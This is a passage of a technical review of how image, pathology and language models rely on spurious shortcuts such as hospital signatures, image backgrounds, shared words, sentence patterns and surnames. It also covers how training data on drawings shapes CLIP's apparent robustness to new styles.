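where z⁺ is the features of the matching copy, the sum runs over all the candidates, s measures similarity and τ is a constant. Both copies come from the same hospital. If a batch has 1,000 candidates drawn equally from ten hospitals, a model that recognises only the hospital can narrow the search to 100, which cuts the loss from log 1,000 to log 100. Nothing in the formula marks that information as irrelevant to medicine. Random colour changes hide some of it, but only so far as they resemble the real differences between hospitals. Most recent pathology models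 use a different method, DINOv2, but it also trains a model to give matching features to different views of one image.

### Measuring hospital signatures in tissue images

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan them. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested whether ten models' features reflected an image's cancer type more strongly than its hospital. For each image, they took the 50 images with the most similar features and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

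PathoROB, a larger benchmark that appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, covers 20 models, about 100,000 small patches of tissue and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with several partners, reports that a simple classifier could identify a patch's hospital from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. PathoROB redefines the robustness index. Among the k most similar patches to each patch, it counts SO, those with the same tissue class from another hospital, and OS, those with a different class from the same hospital. The index adds up these counts over all patches:

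RI = SO / (SO + OS)

The score leaves out patches that match on both tissue class and hospital, or on neither, because they cannot show which matters more. A score of 1 means that all the counted patches match on tissue class, and 0 means that they all match on hospital. The 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites a version of the study from before its journal publication.

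These signatures can lead to wrong diagnoses. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. de Jong and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many errors, using a classifier that gives each patch the most common class among its nearest neighbours. When the classifier used features from the model Phikon-v2 and got a patch wrong, the closest neighbours behind the error came from the patch's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the classifier had to tell breast tissue from colon, which is much easier for a pathologist than many real diagnoses, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often models would err in the clinic.

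### What the robustness index leaves out

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, make three criticisms of PathoROB's index. It counts neighbours but ignores how close they are. It gives one number for a whole dataset, which can hide a group of patches on which the model does badly. It also leaves out any patch whose nearest neighbours include neither of the two informative kinds. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images from Dutch hospitals, the index used only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the model, so it compared models on different patches.

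Their replacement, CRoMa, gives every patch its own score. It finds the five nearest patches of each informative kind, however far away they are, and compares their average distances:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive score means that the same tissue from other hospitals is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. On Camelyon, the models' median scores ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. At 0.20, different tissue from the same hospital is 1.5 times as far away as the same tissue from other hospitals. At −0.44, the same tissue from other hospitals is about 2.6 times as far away as different tissue from the same hospital.

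Switching to CRoMa makes little difference to how models are ranked. The two measures' rankings had a correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon, and ranking models by how accurately a classifier can identify the hospital gives almost the same order. CRoMa is more useful for finding the patches at risk. Even with Virchow2, 12.9% of patches had a CRoMa score of zero or below, and with Hibou-L 99.3% did.

Grisi and colleagues also ran an experiment from PathoROB that resembles the one on pneumonia rates. They trained simple classifiers on each model's features while gradually strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. Models with higher CRoMa scores tended to lose less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. In a similar test on prostate biopsies, four models that process whole slides lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy,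 averaged over the strengths of the link. These results are the most direct evidence that hospital signatures in foundation models do harm, although the researchers deliberately built the misleading training data.

### How far fine-tuning repairs the models

Laboratories can standardise the colours of their images or adjust the features afterwards, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that accuracy still dropped between hospitals when researchers did both. Fine-tuning the model itself has worked better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) improved all ten models they tried, raising the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, whose hospitals played no part in the fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.019 to 0.702, but the older Phikon reached only 0.244. The researchers, most of whom work for the company Waiv, released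 two of the models but had not published their method by September 2026.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) provides an open recipe that uses a public collection of the same tissue samples under 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. The model receives a patch under one combination of stain and scanner and must find the same spot among 900 patches under another. The loss is close to SimCLR's, but all 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so recognising those no longer narrows the search. Training less than 5% of each model's weights this way raised the index of all seven models tested, mostly to about 0.9.

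Part of that gain may be benchmark overfitting, because the team used PathoROB scores to decide which version of each model to keep, as they acknowledge. The gains on 38 other classification tasks are more convincing because those tasks played no part in the choice. Average AUC on them rose for every model, by between 0.009 and 0.038.

On a test built from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, however, scores fell after fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Each site code in the collection stands for one institution and one disease, so a model that recognises the site could infer the cancer type from that alone. Fine-tuning may have removed this shortcut, or it may have erased useful information about the tissue, and the experiments cannot show which. For four of the seven models, confidence also matched accuracy less well after fine-tuning. Neither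 fine-tuning study measured diagnostic accuracy in patients.

Some models may need less repair than the index suggests. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models performed well on slides with new stains and scanners, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. One of these models was TITAN, which lost 18.9% of its above-chance accuracy in the prostate experiment. The two results are probably compatible, because using the hospital's signature helps a classifier fit its training data only if the signature predicts the diagnosis in that data, as it did in the prostate experiment.

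### Why hospital shortcuts persist

Hospital shortcuts persist in specialised medical models. The model's features identify the hospital, and a classifier uses that information to predict the diagnosis, as the networks of 2018 did. Accuracy drops measurably in experiments that vary only the link between hospital and diagnosis. It is unknown how often this causes wrong diagnoses in real clinics. Fine-tuning clearly weakens the hospital information in the features, but showing that it eliminates the failure would require repeating the same experiments on the fine-tuned models and finding little or no loss of accuracy.

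Scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem. BIFOLD found that larger models trained on more varied data were more robust, with a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a controlled comparison of scanners in which neither model size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted robustness.

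The problem also affects medical classifiers trained on features from general image models. Grisi and colleagues tested one such model, DINOv2-B, which learned from everyday images. Its features predicted the hospital with 91% accuracy, so the hospital signature does not come only from pretraining on medical images. DINOv2-B had a higher median CRoMa score than 11 of the 20 pathology models, but it was the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue.

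A general chatbot answers questions about an X-ray without using a classifier trained on one hospital's records. Any shortcut would therefore have to come from the chatbot's own training data, for instance from captions that mention both the scanner and the disease. None of these experiments tested a chatbot. Swapping the left-right markers would be a simple first test, since it only requires submitting edited images.

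Developers of medical classifiers can also collect data from patients with and without the disease in similar proportions at every hospital, so that knowing the hospital does not help predict the disease. They should report accuracy separately for each hospital and include at least one that supplied no training data. They should test the model with suspected cues edited too, because the same shortcut may work at the outside hospital. A clinic should disregard a pooled score such as 0.931 unless it comes with the figures for each hospital, which in that case were 0.805 and 0.733.

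## Spurious correlations in photographs and sentences

Reporting a separate score for each hospital is an example of a more general remedy. Researchers divide a test set into groups by the right answer and the suspected cue, score each group and report the lowest score, known as worst-group accuracy. The usual demonstration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its pictures show birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training pictures, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, so a model can score well just by classifying the background.

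Suppose a model gives these results on 1,000 pictures:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 441 of 450 right | 15 of 50 right |
| Landbirds | 25 of 50 right | 441 of 450 right |

It gets 922 pictures right, an average of 92.2%, but its worst-group accuracy is

min over groups g of (correct in g / pictures in g) = 15/50 = 30%

Rare combinations make small groups, so the figure is often imprecise.

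CLIP can classify these birds without training on Waterbirds, by comparing each picture with a short caption for each class. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for one version of CLIP and 72.9% for a smaller one. Specialised methods for avoiding shortcuts, trained on Waterbirds, reached up to 91.8%.

The team cut out the objects in each picture and put them on plain grey to find out how many of CLIP's errors came from the background. The larger model's score rose to 96.0%. But the team had used the right answer to decide which cut-out CLIP should classify, which gave it an advantage. When they chose the cut-out without the answer, the score rose only to 86.8%. The background misleads CLIP on this test, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

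### Polar bears on grass

Pasted pictures are artificial, and a model trained on web images may rely on different shortcuts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for such shortcuts in real photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They labeled the backgrounds by hand and had one CLIP model name the animals. For each animal, they paired the backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, and kept the pair if accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs on the easy backgrounds and 5,926 on the hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

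The easy background was the more common one for 36 of the 44 animals the team lists. When the team searched a large web collection of captioned images for polar bears, 17 of the top 100 results showed a bear on snow and one showed a bear on grass. For arctic foxes, one of the exceptions, the easy background was slightly rarer.

The CLIP model that had chosen the pairs fell from 67.1% to 37.0%, a drop of 30.2 points. Other CLIP models lost between 6.6 and 24.2 points, and models trained on ImageNet lost between 7.7 and 20.3. Larger CLIP models lost less. Among those trained on the same two billion images, the smallest standard design tested lost 20.0 points and the largest lost 10.6. More data of the same kind hardly helped, since one design lost 20.9 points after training on 400 million images and 20.0 after two billion. Stricter filtering helped more, cutting a larger design's drop from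 16.0 points to 9.4 even though the filtered collection was smaller.

Wang and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that matching images with captions does not protect against such shortcuts. Each image in this setting has a reliable feature, which depends on the animal, and a background feature. In training, the background matches the animal with a fixed probability. If that probability is close to 1 and the background feature is strong, the trained model makes many errors on images where the background and animal do not match. In an experiment with artificially coloured backgrounds, fine-tuning CLIP on captions gave no more robustness than ordinary training on labels.

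### The model that chose the photographs

The ImageNet models generally had smaller drops than CLIP models of the same design, and Wang and colleagues describe them as more robust to the cues in CounterAnimal. But the comparison is unfair, because the team had chosen the pairs by looking for a CLIP model's failures. Their own appendix demonstrates the problem. They rebuilt the dataset using the failures of an ImageNet model, ResNet-50, and the advantage reversed:

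| Model | Drop on pairs chosen with CLIP | Drop on pairs chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, which chose the first pairs | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, which chose the second pairs | 15.4 | 27.7 |

Luck also contributes to a gap selected this way. Suppose an animal has four backgrounds with 150 photographs each, and a model's true accuracy is 60% on all of them. The best and worst measured accuracies will still differ by about 8 points on average, enough to pass the 5-point rule. Luck cannot explain a 30-point drop, but some of that drop was specific to the caption used for selection. When the team averaged over 80 captions instead, the same CLIP model lost 23.5 points.

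Rubinstein and colleagues raised the further objection that the photographs in the hard group may be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. A vulture in a tree, for instance, may be partly hidden by branches, while one in the sky has its wings spread. When the researchers cut out the animals and put them on grey, as they had done with Waterbirds, CLIP's drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. If backgrounds were the whole explanation, the drop should have fallen to about zero. A second method, which marks the animal but leaves the background visible, reduced the drop only from 17.0 points to 15.2. That result is weaker evidence because the background can still influence the model.

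Imprecise cut-outs could leave some background behind, so 8.5 points is not an exact measure of the other causes. But backgrounds probably cause only part of the gap, perhaps about half, and CounterAnimal's headline figures probably overstate how much CLIP relies on them.

### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Chatbots that accept pictures can answer a much wider range of questions, so their possible shortcuts are harder to list in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong. It then helped identify errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. A typical cue is an open umbrella on a sunny day, which can lead a model to answer that it is raining.

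For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without. The team kept the question if any of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue. This left 124 patterns, which they used to test 15 models from 2025 or earlier.

No model scored above 37.9% on the original photographs, although random guessing would give 40.7%. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Every photograph was one that GPT-4o had already got wrong, which makes the below-chance scores less alarming. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on these photographs, the joint lowest result, but 47.0% on generated pictures with the same cues, the third highest. The generated pictures give a fairer comparison between models, and all 15 models still scored at least 30 points lower on them than on ordinary questions.

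But the generated pictures also went through a selection. If a cue had no effect and a model got half of all pictures right, a gap of 30 points would appear by chance about 13% of the time. With three models to choose from and independent errors, that rises to about a third, so some of the 124 patterns may not be real shortcuts. Testing each pattern on newly generated pictures would show which ones are.

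Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only 2 points. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on generated pictures for some of the patterns, a small Qwen model improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on photographs with other patterns, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions.

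Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use the whole scene, and that it did worse on ordinary questions because shortcuts normally help. Another explanation is that it learned a new shortcut, which was to avoid the answer suggested by the most obvious cue. That answer was wrong in every training picture, so avoiding it would work on new patterns and fail on ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training set reduced both the gain and the loss, which fits either explanation.

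### Inferring too much from shared words

Researchers had documented shortcuts in language models well before chatbots became widespread. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "entailed" whenever the hypothesis reused words from the premise, and tested this with a dataset called HANS.

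One example has the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that checks only for shared words answers "entailed". That is wrong because the judge paid the actor. If the premise were "The judge was paid by the actor", the same shortcut would give the right answer. A test made up mostly of pairs like this second one would not reveal that the model relies on the shortcut.

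The usual training set, MNLI, encourages this shortcut. Among its 392,702 examples, 2,158 fit the shared-words rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

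The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the 30,000 pairs in HANS and the wrong answer for the other half. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested did well on MNLI and on the first half of HANS, but in most cases they got less than 10% of the second half right. BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object. People recruited online scored 75% on the first half and 77% on the second, so they found the test difficult but did not make the same one-sided errors.

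The researchers then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data. Most of the models now did very well on HANS, and BERT also improved on a separate dataset of comparisons. But when all the passive sentences in the added data came from pairs without entailment, BERT scored 0% on passive pairs where the premise did entail the hypothesis. It had probably learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

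Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten later models eight solved examples from MNLI and then 600 pairs from HANS. GPT-4 scored 97% where the shortcut worked and 64% where it failed. The second figure is an average of three quite different results:

| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | GPT-4's accuracy on such pairs |
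|---|---|---|
| The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 94% |
| The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 48% |
| If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 49% |

The basic shared-words shortcut had therefore largely faded by 2023, but two narrower versions, which rely on consecutive words or a complete clause, apparently had not. A general tendency to answer "entailed" would have lowered all three scores.

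Asking the models to describe the grammar before answering often lowered their scores, with GPT-4's falling from 64% to 58% on the difficult half. These were 2023 models following a scripted analysis, so the result is poor evidence about current models trained to reason.

The improvement since BERT is hard to interpret. BERT was fine-tuned on all of MNLI, where the shortcut usually works, whereas GPT-4 received only eight MNLI examples. GPT-4 may also have trained on HANS, which had been public for four years. BERT's results also varied widely. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that BERT models with similar scores on the ordinary test scored anywhere from 5% to 55% on one difficult category of HANS.

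HANS may also exaggerate the original failure, because its sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that fine-tuned models scored 56.2% on HANS pairs with many shared words and no entailment, but 93.6% on such pairs from MNLI. The second figure may be too favourable, though, because many of the MNLI pairs probably contain negations, which models can handle with another shortcut.

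### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A model can also learn shortcuts from the grammar of a question. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied patterns in the order of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a name. If questions about geography usually follow one pattern, a model may take the pattern as a sign that the answer is a place. In one example, a model answered "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?".

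The team tested this by fine-tuning the open OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the original pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. It was still 93% accurate when the team replaced key words with their opposites, so the pattern mattered more than those words. Random words, as in the question about Paris, lowered accuracy to 13%, so the Paris example is not typical of this experiment.

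The training sentences were deliberately vague. In one pattern, a subject is described only as "generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something. Many completions of such a sentence are true, and only the pattern indicates which fact the researchers want. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn to rely on patterns, but it probably overstates how strongly they do so when the wording makes the question clear.

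The evidence from finished models is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 69% with familiar patterns to 36% with unfamiliar ones. But the team didn't know which patterns GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it did not. They then reworded the instructions with synonyms and tested again. An instruction that was confusing for some reason other than unfamiliarity would probably still be confusing after rewording, so the method itself produces part of the drop, much as CounterAnimal's does.

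Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they tested no reasoning models. Zewe's MIT News article is less cautious and says that even the most powerful models can make this mistake. Shaib and colleagues also found that learned links between patterns and subjects can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Surnames and confident false statements

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the strength of a spurious correlation. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A person's surname determined the linked attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The team trained small language models on half of these people, then asked the models about people absent from the training data, for whom the honest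 answer is "I don't know".

When ρ was high, the models confidently gave the answer that fitted the surname, even when it was false. Most methods for detecting such false statements, called hallucinations, rely on signs of uncertainty. But with ρ at 0.9, a model using only the surname can give its guess a probability of about 90%, which leaves little uncertainty to detect. The performance of the five detectors that Wang and colleagues tested, including one that reads the model's internal activity, dropped sharply as ρ increased.

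The team also proved a version of this result for a simplified model with labels of +1 and −1. Where a spurious cue predicts +1 correctly 99% of the time, the average label is

0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

With enough data, a model that generalises well outputs about 0.98 for every new case with that cue, including the 1% where the label is −1. A detector that treats outputs below a threshold as doubtful will miss those errors if the threshold is under 0.98.

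Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people became less effective as ρ rose. The models also recalled fewer facts about the people in their training data. Increasing their size from 100 million to one billion parameters did not help, though even the largest was small by current standards.

To look for the same effect in real models, the researchers gave factual questions to GPT-5 and three open models. They measured how often the subject of each question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. If A and B are the sets of articles that mention each one, the overlap is

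J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If 40 articles mention the subject, 60 mention the answer and 20 mention both, J is 20/80, or 0.25. With greater overlap, the models were more confident and more consistent, and detectors on two of the open models did worse. In the group with the highest overlap, most of these detectors were barely better than chance.

The GPT-5 results are correlational, whereas the surname experiment was an intervention. Subjects and answers that often appear together may differ from other pairs in many ways, such as how famous they are. High confidence in these pairs is also often justified, because correct answers tend to appear alongside their subjects too. The results are therefore compatible with the surname mechanism but do not establish that it caused the false answers.

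### Why old tests overstate progress

Foundation models still rely on shortcuts, but not always the same ones. The simplest shortcut based on shared words had faded by GPT-4, and larger CLIP models with cleaner training data depended less on the backgrounds in CounterAnimal. Newer studies have found models relying on other cues, including sentence patterns, surnames and misleading objects in a scene. Some of these may be old shortcuts that nobody had looked for. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the correlation, which establish the mechanism well but leave the amount of harm in ordinary use uncertain.

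A test built around an old model's shortcuts usually makes a new model look better than it is. Suppose both models misclassify 20% of all photographs, but the new model misclassifies only a quarter of the photographs that the old one does. On a test made only of the old model's errors, the old model scores 0% and the new one 75%, although they are equally accurate overall. A test made only of the new model's errors would reverse the scores.

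Developers should therefore search for shortcuts again in each new model. As with adaptive overfitting, they should split their data, using one half to find suspicious cues and the other to measure the effect of editing them. They should report worst-group accuracy alongside the average. If they fine-tune the model to ignore a cue, they need to test cases where the obvious answer is right, in case the model has learned to avoid it.

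Anyone who relies on a detector of false statements should test it on questions where a tempting association suggests the wrong answer, such as the birthplace of a person whose surname suggests a different country. For important facts, the detector should check the answer against a reliable source, because a model's confidence may reflect only how common the association is.

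## Dataset shift from photographs to drawings

Drawings are a useful test of how image classifiers cope with dataset shift. People easily recognise a pencil sketch of a dog, even though it lacks the colour and fur texture that classifiers often depend on. When most models learned from ImageNet's photographs, researchers could be fairly sure that the style of a drawing was new to the models they tested. That assumption became doubtful once developers began training on images from across the web.

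### How CLIP classifies without labeled examples

CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images. The task, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, was to pick out which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts belonged to a given image. Training moves an image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other texts.

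To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP then chooses

class = the c that maximises cos(u, v_c)

where u is the list of numbers for the picture, v_c is the list for the caption of class c, and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. This is called zero-shot classification, because the user supplies no labeled examples. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled photographs on which such networks train.

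CLIP also lost much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models on other kinds of image. Two common tests are ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R, which has renditions such as paintings and sculptures of 200 of those classes. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 63.4% on ImageNet's photographs, 42.3% on the sketches and 69.2% on the renditions, according to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). A model trained on ImageNet that scored 68% on the photographs would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches. The renditions score is hard to compare with the other two because a test with 200 classes has fewer possible wrong answers.

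OpenAI compared ImageNet models to students who pass an exam by studying only past papers. When it fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven related datasets did not improve. But CLIP itself correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP attributes this to a lack of similar images in the training data, and calls it naive to assume that a large and varied training set will cover everything.

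### Effective robustness

Models that do better on photographs usually do better on drawings too, so a high score on drawings may only reflect a better model overall. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers plot the accuracy of many baseline models, usually ones trained on ImageNet, on the original and the shifted test, and fit a line β through the points. The effective robustness of another model f is

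ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(original accuracy of f)

Suppose three baseline models score 60%, 70% and 80% on photographs and 10%, 20% and 30% on drawings. The line is then β(x) = x − 50. For a new model that scores 70% on photographs, the line predicts 20% on drawings. If the model actually scores 50% on drawings, its effective robustness is 50 − 20 = 30 points. Its accuracy still drops 20 points from photographs to drawings, so the shift can harm even a model with high effective robustness.

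The measure can also make a worse model look more robust. Replacing a quarter of the baseline model's answers with random guesses, which are almost always wrong when there are 1,000 classes, lowers its accuracy from 80% to 60% on photographs and from 30% to 22.5% on drawings. The line predicts 10% on drawings for a model with 60% on photographs, so the damaged model appears to have gained 12.5 points of robustness. Comparisons are therefore safest between models with similar accuracy on photographs.

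### Captions, size and training method ruled out

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and the training objective.

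Earlier experiments had made dataset size an unlikely cause. Models trained on random subsets of a dataset were less accurate, but their effective robustness stayed the same.

To test the effect of training on captions, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained networks on these captions with CLIP's method and similar networks on the class labels. Both groups fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. But the best network trained on captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so a small benefit from captions would have been hard to detect.

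A second experiment is more convincing because it started from data that do produce robustness, a collection of 15 million Flickr images. The team trained a model on the images alone with SimCLR, the method that matches two altered copies of a picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose titles or descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class. The result came close to CLIP's with hardly any use of language:

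| Training on the same Flickr images | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class names only | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The wording of the captions used for classification made no real difference either. Across more than a hundred experiments, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, which random guessing would also do. Models trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's also showed little or no effective robustness.

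The remaining explanation was the training images. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a more diverse training set, but they did not establish which property of it mattered. A wide range of photographs might teach a model to recognize a dog in any style. Or the training set might include many drawings of dogs from the web. In that case, the model could do just as well on ImageNet-Sketch but still fail on a style it had never seen.

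### Removing near-copies, then the whole style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a public web dataset that other groups use to train their own versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in LAION-400M, but up to 69% of those with near-duplicates.

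The team then removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch t, they deleted any web image x for which

s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z

where s measures how similar two images are in content and style. The remaining web images were then no closer to the test than ImageNet's were. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Since the ImageNet line predicts about 14%, effective robustness fell only from about 36 points to 31. Near-copies of the test evidently explained little of CLIP's advantage.

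But many drawings remained. If the test included a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted the sketches most similar to it but left sketches of cats and chairs, and a model can still learn from those how pencil lines represent objects. The researchers acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured performance on an unfamiliar style.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separates two problems. The first is *sample contamination*, ordinary leakage in which the training data contain the test images or near-copies of them. The second is *domain contamination*, in which the training data contain other images of the same kind, such as sketches of different objects. Domain contamination is harmless if the goal is only to recognise sketches, but it means that a sketch test no longer measures how well the model generalises to a new style.

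To find the drawings, people labeled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of the collection, and 12,000 from common test sets. They labeled an image natural if it kept fine texture, a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, and ambiguous if it was unclear. The team trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images they selected were correct. By this count, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 collection with the close matches removed.

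The team then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on the same number of images from other mixtures. They also removed misplaced images from the tests:

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

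The models recognised photographs about equally well, so the low score on renditions does not reflect a generally weaker model. As the last row shows, replacing natural images with clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy, without the many ambiguous pictures that the random sample also contains.

Training on more photographs seems unlikely to close the gap. At training set sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images consistently scored about 40% as high on most rendition tests as models trained on a random sample. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on about seven times as many images as the largest of these experiments used, so applying the result to that model requires some extrapolation.

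Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only the "illusion" of generalising to new domains. This is mostly right for drawings, but somewhat too strong. A score of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. CLIP trained only on natural images also kept its full effective robustness on tests of unusual photographs, such as objects at odd angles. The experiment does not show whether this robustness comes from a more general ability or from similar photographs in the training data.

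### How far variety helps with a new style

A model that has seen several styles of drawing may cope better with a new one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training small CLIP models on photographs and selectively adding other styles. Training almost entirely on photographs gave 19.5% accuracy on sketches. Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%. Also including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%, so the other styles had closed about 43% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. On quick doodles, however, CLIP failed no matter which other styles the team added.

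Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1% when the team added sketches of some classes that were possible answers in the test but never the right ones. The model may have learned the shortcut of labeling every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. Using sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy to 36.9%, which supports this explanation.

The older tests are now poor measures of this ability. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), four newer CLIP models failed on only 6.3% to 9.5% of ImageNet-R. Because the four models learned from different collections, the paper suggests that how well a model handles artistic styles depends little on its training data. But those collections all come from the web and presumably contain many renditions, so the comparison cannot show how the models would perform without them. Researchers still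 treat drawings as unfamiliar to CLIP. *SCAP* (2025) describes ImageNet-Sketch as very different from CLIP's training data, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses it as a test outside the training distribution. OpenAI's training images are not public, but the number of renditions in LAION makes this view hard to defend.

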